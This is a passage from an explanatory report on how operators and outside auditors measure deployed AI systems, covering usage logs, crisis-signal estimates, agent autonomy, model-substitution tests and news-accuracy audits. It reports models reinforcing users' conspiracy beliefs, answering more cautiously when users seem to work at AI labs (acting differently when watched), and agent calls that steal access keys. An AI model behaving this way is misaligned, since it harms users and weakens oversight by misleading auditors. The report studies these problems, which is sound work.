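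Clio also helped to find errors in Anthropic's other safety classifiers. The researchers had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where the score disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had missed many translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers treated the model's score as ground truth. Its correlation with human ratings was high (0.84), but the score was still imperfect, so where it disagreed with the classifiers, we can conclude only that at least one of them was wrong.

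Anthropic has since used Clio to measure specific harms, and similar methods to study AI agents. OpenAI's researchers have generally had a model assign each message to a category from a fixed list. Fixed categories make it easier to compare months, but researchers can count only what they defined in advance.

### What people use ChatGPT for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed identifying details, and a model then classified each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers did not read any of the messages. They checked the classifiers against human labels on conversations from WildChat, a public collection, because its users had agreed to share their text.

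Practical guidance, looking for information, and writing together made up about 77 per cent of conversations. Tutoring or teaching accounted for about 10 per cent of messages, computer programming for 4.2 per cent, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9 per cent. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent of the total in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. Work use grew from 213 million to 716 million messages a day, but other use grew faster, from 238 million to 1.9 billion.

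Classifying messages as work or non-work shows how hard it is to infer intent from text. The classifier's instructions give "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message that is probably not for work. This is a sensible guess, but a beautician could ask the same question for a client. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that for categories like this they "never directly observe the ground truth", and that the results are best guesses of the kind a human reader would make. Agreement between the model and human readers can't show that the labels are correct, because the readers don't know who sent the message either.

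The researchers needed other information to learn more about the users. They estimated the proportions of men and women from first names, and found that the share of active users with typically masculine names fell from about 80 per cent soon after launch to 48 per cent in June 2025. For age, they used what users had reported themselves. For occupation and education, an outside company matched about 130,000 users to publicly available data and released results only for groups of at least 100. The number of users is also approximate, since a person with two accounts is counted twice.

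The study also tried to measure answer quality by looking for satisfaction or annoyance in the user's next message. By July 2025, interactions classified as good outnumbered those classified as bad by more than four to one. This method helps detect answers that users can see are poor. But if a customer thanked the pharmacy's chatbot for a wrong dose, the interaction would count as good, and if the customer left without replying, it would count as unknown.

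Usage records can also change because people switch tools. Technical help fell from 12 per cent of ChatGPT messages to about 5 per cent in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding tools that reach the models through OpenAI's API, the interface for other companies' software. The study did not cover API use, so the measured share could have fallen while total use of OpenAI's models for programming grew.

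### Signs of crisis among hundreds of millions of users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress when using ChatGPT:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
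| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two columns for suicide measure slightly different things, because the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so even 0.07 per cent would be about 560,000 people a week. The categories overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

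These are estimates of signs in text, and OpenAI does not present them as diagnoses. A novelist writing a manic character's speech or a nurse describing a patient might produce text with the same signs. Someone in a crisis might ask only about train times. OpenAI has written that signs of risk can be spread across several messages or buried in ordinary conversation, so a classifier that reads one message at a time may miss them. The records don't usually show what happened next. If a user stops replying after ChatGPT suggests a crisis line, they may have called it or closed the app.

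In the announcement, OpenAI also estimated from live traffic that an update to GPT-5 had led to about 65 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental-health conversations. The estimate depends on what counts as a good response, and clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the results. It compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The announcement does not give the classifiers' error rates, but an example with invented rates shows how large the effect can be.

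### Correcting a prevalence estimate

Suppose that 0.07 per cent of conversations have some trait, and that a classifier flags 90 per cent of those (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99 per cent of the rest unflagged (its specificity). Out of a million conversations, 700 have the trait and the classifier flags 630 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,300, which is 9,993. That makes 10,623 flags, or about 1.06 per cent of conversations, and only about 6 per cent of the flags are right.

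The flagged rate is 15 times the true rate. The formula that corrected the rate of unsafe answers earlier works here too, and epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. With *q* again the flagged rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, it becomes

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Here the formula gives (0.010623 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000623 / 0.89, or 0.07 per cent. The problem is that the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. The next table shows the results when the operator applies the formula to the same flags with slightly wrong assumptions.

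| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.0% (correct) | 0.07% |
| 80% | 99.0% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 0.18% |
| 90% | 98.9% | −0.04% |

A ten-point error in sensitivity barely changes the estimate, but a 0.1-point error in specificity can more than double it or make it negative. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 points, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 38,000 correctly labelled conversations without the trait, and the last two rows show that this still isn't precise enough. Measuring it to within 0.01 points would take about 3.8 million.

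Having people check a sample of the flags is much cheaper. If careful reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations, they should find about 59 real cases. Allowing for chance, the share of correct flags would then be between about 4.5 and 7.4 per cent. If sensitivity is 90 per cent, the prevalence would be between about 0.05 and 0.09 per cent. But the operator must let people read the conversations that users would probably most want to keep private.

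Checking flagged conversations doesn't reveal how many cases the classifier missed. In this example it missed 70 among 989,377 unflagged conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 14,000 of them to find one. If the classifier caught 45 per cent of cases but the operator assumed it caught 90 per cent, the operator's estimate of the total would be half the real figure.

False positives inflate a count of users more than a count of conversations, because one false flag is enough to count a user. With a 1 per cent false-positive rate and independent errors, someone who has 20 conversations a week, none with the trait, would have an 18 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. OpenAI could hardly have arrived at 0.07 per cent of users with such a classifier unless it corrected or checked the results. Its real classifiers are presumably far more specific, but what they detect is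 also rarer. If the figure of 0.01 per cent of messages is uncorrected, a false-positive rate of 0.005 per cent would account for half of it.

### Conversations that could leave users worse off

Anthropic also used Clio to study a subtler harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave users holding false beliefs, making moral judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their values. In one group of conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. In another, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word.

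A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of risk. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Severe signs of vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one in 300 conversations.

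The rate varies widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Since software made up about 40 per cent of use, the overall rate would rise if programmers moved to a separate product, even if Claude's behaviour stayed the same.

The classifier checks were weaker than they may appear. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every moderate case as severe would pass this test and greatly overstate the severe rate. The first filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations that had a moderate or severe rating on any measure. The group descriptions show that some conversations were wrongly flagged for treating Claude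 as a master when the user had told Claude to act as a servant.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred, such as a user writing that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.052 per cent), and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. The interval is narrow because the sample is very large, but it covers only sampling error. A false-positive rate of 0.02 per cent would change the first result much more than sampling error would.

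Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because a user who comes to regret something may never return to say so. Most users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them, and so expressed no regret. This is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false positives would inflate the figures, and the study doesn't establish which effect is larger. Privacy rules also limited the analysis to one conversation at a time, so a person who asks Claude to make one more decision for them every week would look in each record like someone asking for advice.

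To see whether the problem was growing, the researchers needed older conversations, but Anthropic keeps ordinary ones only for a limited time. They instead used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The rate of moderate or severe risk in these conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest subjects. This may be because Claude changed, users became more willing to confide in it, or different people started leaving ratings. The short retention period for ordinary conversations protects users' privacy, but it leaves the operator without a good baseline for detecting drift.

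Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They also did so when there were signs that they had adopted a distorted belief, but not when they had acted against their values, which they often regretted. An operator that used approval ratings to track users' welfare could therefore mistake some harm for success.

### How much freedom people give agents

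Operators of AI agents can record what the agents do as well as what they say. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) combined two kinds of record, each with a large gap. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API, which thousands of businesses use to build their own agents. The second came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish.

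In Claude Code, the typical stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. Duration is only a rough measure of independence, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the logs don't show whether someone is watching closely or glancing at the screen now and then. People who reach 750 sessions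 within a few months may also have been unusual from the start.

The API records covered many more kinds of work, but Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into one session, so it had Claude judge each tool call from the context sent with it. About 80 per cent of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Anthropic checked the labels and found that Claude had sometimes seen human involvement where there was none, so it treats the 73 per cent as an upper bound. But a customer might review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see.

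The sample also counts calls, so an agent that edits files 500 times has 500 times the weight of one that sends a single payment. It therefore reflects the volume of activity reasonably well, but is a poor guide to the number of agents or how much harm they could do. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls.

Some of the most alarming actions may not have been real. One group of calls involved stealing access keys through code disguised as ordinary software development. Anthropic believes many of these were security tests but couldn't confirm this from its records. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades its agents ordered took place.

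Anthropic has since published a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, to find out whether people without formal training in programming can direct an agent through complex technical work. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it is better suited to comparing people than to tracking how one person's habits change. Session logs don't record a user's training unless the user mentions it, and code that works during a session may fail later on someone else's computer.

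Such measurements can quickly go out of date when the product changes. In the February study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August and updated in October, announced a new default for most individual and team plans. An automated check now reviews each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. If far more actions now proceed without a person's approval, the new default will be the main reason, so a comparison with February's 20 and 40 per cent would be poor evidence of whether people trust the agent more.

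### Activity that the records miss

These studies describe only the activity that the operator could store and was willing to analyse. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results. Chatterji and colleagues also left out users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, anyone who gave an age under 18, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These choices were reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but leaving out banned accounts removes some of the worst misuse, and people may be more likely to delete conversations about sensitive subjects, such as an overdose.

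Other activity never reaches the model's developer, or reaches it only in pieces:

| Activity | What the developer can usually see |
|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | The full text, for a limited time |
| Business customers whose contracts forbid retention | No stored conversations |
| Agents that customers build on the API | Separate requests, without the surrounding system |
| A model that another company hosts | Whatever the host agrees to share |
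| A model that users download and run themselves | Nothing, unless they choose to report it |
| What people do after a conversation | Only what they come back and mention |

The activity missing from an operator's records is probably unlike the activity in them. Hospitals and law firms have strong reasons to forbid retention, as someone planning a crime does to download a model. Users also differ between companies. Programming made up 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages, but Chatterji and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it made up 33 per cent of work-related conversations with Claude. The two samples are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to make either company's records a poor guide to the other's users.

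An operator can at least calculate how much the activity it can't measure might affect the overall rate of a problem. If it can measure a share *c* of activity and finds the problem at rate *m* there, the rate across all activity lies between *cm* and *cm* + (1 − *c*). With 90 per cent coverage and a measured rate of 0.1 per cent, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.09 to 10.09 per cent. To narrow the range, the operator has to assume something about the unmeasured 10 per cent. If the problem is at most five times as common there as in the measured activity, the overall rate is at most 0.14 per cent. The operator can't get that assumption from the same logs, but it might test it by asking a few business customers to share a sample of their conversations.

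A company's monitoring can miss activity even on its own systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in October 2026 that in July, 75 to 94 per cent of one class of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. When an agent runs across several companies' services, each company may hold only part of the record. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the unsolved problems of monitoring.

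Sometimes the people responsible for oversight don't know that a system exists. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow AI" for systems that engineers put into use without a formal review. It proposes software that would scan a company's existing monitoring platforms and register any AI system it finds there. This could help where engineers have connected a new system to the usual monitoring but skipped the review. The scan would still miss a program that sends its requests through an employee's personal account and writes no logs.

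Better logging can't capture work that people do outside the system. A pharmacist might copy a chatbot's answer into an email, correct the dose and send it to a patient. The chatbot's log would contain the wrong dose and no sign of the correction, just as it would if the pharmacist had sent the answer unchanged.

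## What outsiders learn by querying and sampling a live system

Journalists, academics and customers can't read an operator's logs, but they can open an account and ask questions. They need no permission, and they test the system the public uses, at least as it behaves on that day and for that account. They may repeat the same questions for months to detect changes, use scripted accounts to see whether different people get different answers, or grade a sample of answers to estimate how often the system is wrong.

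### The dispute over whether GPT-4 got worse

In 2023, many users suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, on several kinds of task. The most widely discussed task was to say whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, and GPT-4 did far worse in June than in March.

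The original test used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) replied by testing the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version was good at telling primes from composites, but a test containing only primes made the March version look excellent and the June version look hopeless. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction.

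The mix of numbers in the test determines the score of a model that always gives the same answer and does no arithmetic at all:

| Numbers in the test | Always "prime" | Always "composite" |
|---|---|---|
| Only primes | 100% | 0% |
| Half primes, half composites | 50% | 50% |
| Random numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | 11% | 89% |

A later version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, and its June version answered "composite" 98.7 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

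GPT-4's 84 per cent in March may not reflect real skill, because many of the composites in the test could be spotted from their last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts, but Chen and colleagues drew from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84 per cent. The score doesn't show whether GPT-4 did this.

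Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat often, while cheaper fine-tuning afterwards affects which of them it displays. Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this reading. They asked GPT-4 how many "happy numbers", defined by repeatedly squaring and adding digits, lie in a given range. Between March and June, its accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 per cent when the prompt told it to reason step by step, but rose from 27.0 to 32.0 per cent without that instruction. The June version mostly didn't write out its reasoning even when told to, and its average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10.

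The drop on programming tasks had a similar explanation. The June version of GPT-4 added text around its code, and the test failed any answer that would not run exactly as written, without checking whether the code itself was correct.

A lower score on a fixed set of prompts shows that the answers to those prompts have changed. To conclude that the model has lost an ability, a tester would also have to try other prompts that might bring it out. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a business whose software relied on the old answers would have had a broken product even if the model had kept the ability. Zou later told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

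### Separating change from chance

Comparing a chatbot's answers on two dates can also mislead, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot answers a question wrongly 20 per cent of the time and never changes. A tester who asks once in March and once in June has a 32 per cent chance of getting one right answer and one wrong one. Even with 50 answers on each date, the difference between the two error rates has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

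More frequent queries help. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. More recently, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions, but some presented outdated information as current or described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

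Ten weeks of daily answers can show whether a mistake is occasional or constant. They can't make 22 questions representative of everything people ask.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests how chatbots handle false claims. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone who repeats an audit weeks later will probably get different answers, and calls this evidence that chatbots evolve. New articles and model updates explain part of the variation, but some would occur even between queries made on the same afternoon. Auditors can measure how much only by repeating queries close together.

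### Scripted accounts

Chatbots that remember earlier conversations may give different advice to different people. An auditor can measure this by creating accounts that differ in one respect and asking the same question from all of them. To test a pharmacy's chatbot, for example, an auditor might mention a pregnancy from 100 accounts on Monday and a holiday from another 100, then ask from all 200 on Wednesday which painkiller to take. If 12 answers to the first group and 4 to the second were unsafe for the person asking, the difference would be 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of more than 7 percentage points. The auditor would have some evidence of a difference but only a rough estimate of its size.

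The accounts also need to match in other ways, such as location, device and time of day. Companies often test new versions on some of their users, so even identical accounts may reach different versions of the system. Comparing two groups of identical accounts that run the same script shows how much results can differ for reasons other than the script.

In a 2026 experiment, the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing whom they appeared to be talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An auditor who writes like an AI researcher might therefore see a more careful system than the public does. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, but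 newer ones no longer do so visibly.

An account with an ordinary history may avoid this problem, but a history scripted in a week is a poor imitation of two years of confiding in a chatbot. This method also tests only the differences that the auditor thought of. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, makes the related objection that sampling real conversations at random doesn't anticipate new problems.

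### Testing whether a provider serves the model it names

Many companies sell access to models that others developed. A customer pays for a named model but receives only text, so the provider could save money by quietly substituting a cheaper model or by quantising the named one, which means storing its weights less precisely. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to detect such changes from outside.

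Their method is a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, usually one run from the developer's published weights, and collects several answers from each. Even two copies of the same model will give varied answers, so the test asks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source. It uses a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

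distance = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

Gao and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they had the same character or token. For a smaller example using whole words, suppose the reference model answers "cold" three times and "flu" once, and the service answers "flu" three times and "cold" once. Half of the pairs of answers within each set match, as do three-eighths of the pairs between the sets. The distance between the sets is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375, or 0.25.

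The tester can judge whether 0.25 is large by permutation, which means pooling the eight answers, dividing them into two new sets of four and recalculating the distance. There are 70 ways to do this, and 34 give a distance of at least 0.25, so chance could easily explain the result. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the tester could reject the service only if one set were all "cold" and the other all "flu", which happens in 2 of the 70 divisions. For larger samples, a computer tries many random divisions and sets the threshold at the distance that only 5 per cent of them exceed. Gao and colleagues mostly set the threshold in their simulations by drawing fresh pairs of samples from the reference model, and found the same trends with permutation.

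Researchers tested whether they could detect changes to a model by having models continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages. With about ten answers per passage, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for models that had been quantised or given a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI text. It more easily detected when the model had been replaced with an entirely different one.

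In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the published weights. The test had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected among the 31 services. Testing a service with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's services failed the test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

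A failed test does not show that a provider cheated, since it might have changed a setting or made a mistake. Nor does it show that the provider's answers were worse, since the distance was only moderately related to accuracy on programming problems. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses this connection, and others can check the results using its released code and data.

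### Partial substitution and honest variation

A dishonest provider can substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that choose those requests at random, or that recognise an audit's questions and send only those to the advertised model. If a provider recognises every audit question, asking more of them won't expose the substitution.

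Honest providers also differ, for example by adding their own system prompt or discouraging repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish such differences from partial substitution. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A provider's settings tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, so the method first adjusts the temperature to remove that shift. It then counts the answers that remain very surprising and compares the count with a threshold that allows for a range of legitimate settings.

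On 26 services that appeared honest, *API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. Its researchers simulated cheating by mixing in answers from cheaper models. When 10 per cent of 200 answers came from a substitute, the method detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and of a newer one, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), never detected it in short answers once their thresholds allowed for the same legitimate settings. Gao and colleagues' 2024 audit allowed only for two levels of numerical precision, so some of the 11 services that failed may have been running the right model with unusual but legitimate settings.

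*API-TAIL* also has a serious blind spot. With ordinary user settings, it detected an older Qwen model from one host 69 per cent of the time, but never detected the same model from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. Detection can therefore depend on how the host runs the substitute as well as on which model it is.

Other recent tests look beyond the wording of answers. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that text-based tests can falsely accuse an honest provider, and instead compares which tools a model chooses in prepared situations. In its evaluation, its test correctly identified all 630 pairs of different models as mismatches. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverted, and *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) examines whether a provider delivers the amount of reasoning a customer bought.

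Some resellers do seem to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another charged 9 per cent more than the official price for GPT-4o mini and appeared to use a version of Qwen2.5. These identifications are based on the style of the answers, so they give strong grounds for suspicion but don't show which models the services were running.

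For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, outsiders have no published weights to use as a reference. They can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, but they can check that service for changes only against answers they saved earlier. People who use a chat website have even fewer options. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that they usually see a fixed interface and can't control how the system samples its answers.

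Even a perfect identity test would miss a change like the deleted line in the pharmacy chatbot's instructions, because the model stayed the same.

### Grading 2,709 answers about the news

Measuring the quality of answers usually takes more work, because someone has to decide which ones are good. One of the largest outside assessments so far is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?"

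Journalists at the broadcasters then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked the accuracy of facts and quotations, whether the cited sources supported the claims, whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact, whether the assistant had added its own views, and whether there was enough context. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists found at least one significant problem of some kind in 45 per cent of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81 per cent.

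| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the lowest rate of significant factual errors, so the ranking depends on which property is measured. The 45 per cent includes answers with significant sourcing problems, and an answer could fall into that category simply by citing no sources, so the figure is not the share of false answers. The EBU found significant accuracy problems, which include misquotations, in 20 per cent of answers.

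The graders were independent of the AI companies but had a stake in the results. Broadcasters worry about losing audiences to AI assistants, and the EBU used the report to call for more control over how assistants use broadcasters' content. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism among them, but it couldn't stop a journalist from being too strict with all four. Project teams checked every significant problem the journalists recorded, which should have removed some false alarms but was less likely to find problems the journalists had missed.

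### Why 45 per cent is not the rate users meet

The 2,709 answers covered only 30 questions, and some questions were much harder than others. Excluding sourcing, 48 per cent of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9 per cent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Another 30 questions could have produced a noticeably different rate, so the margin of error is larger than the roughly two percentage points expected from 2,709 independent answers.

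The questions came from real searches and were not designed to trick the assistants. However, the organisers chose topics that as many broadcasters as possible had covered, and weighted every question equally. They also had to choose the topics well in advance, which left out many fast-moving stories. Assistants tend to do worse on those stories, so the test was probably easier than everyday news use.

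Other choices made the test less like everyday use, with effects that are harder to predict. Each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and broadcasters that normally blocked AI companies from their websites lifted those blocks for the test. The organisers used free versions with default settings and started a new conversation for each question. A paying customer who asks follow-up questions, or whose assistant remembers earlier chats, uses a somewhat different system.

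The overall rate of 45 per cent also counts the four assistants equally, though they have different numbers of users. If 80 per cent of people used ChatGPT and the rest were divided evenly among the other three, the same results would give an overall rate of 38 per cent.

Finally, the answers came from less than three weeks in 2025. By the time the report appeared in October, ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 per cent in a similar, earlier BBC test to 37 per cent in this one. In the EBU's press release (2025), the broadcasters said they were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But the EBU was still using the old figures in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows.

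A later test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard gave a different picture. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. This result doesn't contradict the EBU's, because a chatbot can be good at rejecting well-known propaganda and still cite the wrong article about a trade dispute.

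Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes another news benchmark, in which about 30 per cent of answers contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT had the lowest rate, at about 9 per cent, and Gemini's was 25 per cent, but Gemini did better than ChatGPT on factual accuracy in the EBU's results. The questions, model versions and definition of an error differed between the two studies, so comparing them can't show whether either assistant improved.

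### Cost, permission and systems without a public interface

Outside audits have a great advantage over an operator's own records because other people can repeat and correct them. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' answers, which Narayanan and Kapoor used to find the problem with the prime-number test. An operator that made the same mistake in an internal report might never find out.

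How often outsiders can repeat an audit depends largely on who has to judge the answers. *API-TAIL* needs less than $0.16 of API use and a few minutes on one graphics processor to test a service, so a customer could run it every day. The EBU study needed 271 journalists, and its organisers acknowledged that they could not easily keep up with model updates and wanted faster methods. An AI grader would be cheaper, but someone would still have to check its grades against human judgements. Even when queries are cheap, a few hundred will usually miss a rare failure.

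A company's terms of service may also forbid automated queries or accounts in invented names, and the company can close any accounts it detects. Researchers who obey the terms may have to ask fewer questions or give up scripted accounts, while those who don't may face legal trouble. A company that recognises an auditor's accounts could leave them open but treat them differently, and the auditor might not find out.

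Many important systems have no public interface. A patient can't send test cases to the software that ranks people on a hospital's waiting list, and a journalist can't open an account with an agent that a bank uses internally. Outsiders can collect the decisions that people receive, but to change one detail of a case and submit it again, they need the operator's cooperation or a regulator that can demand access.

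## What audits with inside access have found

When an operator cooperates, auditors can examine its unreleased models, monitor settings and incident reports, as well as the written reasoning that its products don't show users. They can also ask staff what happened. In return, the operator usually has a say in what the auditors examine and publish.

### What inside access adds

Until recently, outside testers of leading models often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists several things such tests miss. Companies use new models internally, often long before they release them, so a model could do serious damage before any outsider tests it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place agents run and how staff respond to a worrying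 result. Apollo adds that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues, for the same reasons, that auditors should examine the company as a whole. It calls judging the whole from a part an abstraction error. At the pharmacy, for example, the chatbot might answer every test question about dosage safely, while anyone in the marketing department can edit its instructions and nobody reads the complaints. An auditor who tested only the chatbot would report that the system is safe, but an edit might make it unsafe a week later.

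Under the proposal, auditors would cover computing hardware and governance as well as software, and consider four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Testing a chatbot's answers can provide some evidence about the first two. But it can't show whether a thief could copy the weights, because that depends on locks, passwords and staff.

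### What an auditor takes on trust

The proposal's four assurance levels differ mainly in how much of the company's word the auditor has to accept.

| Level | Basis for the conclusions | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company says | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum for leading AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, fewer unchecked statements and a view of risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
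| 3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all the relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

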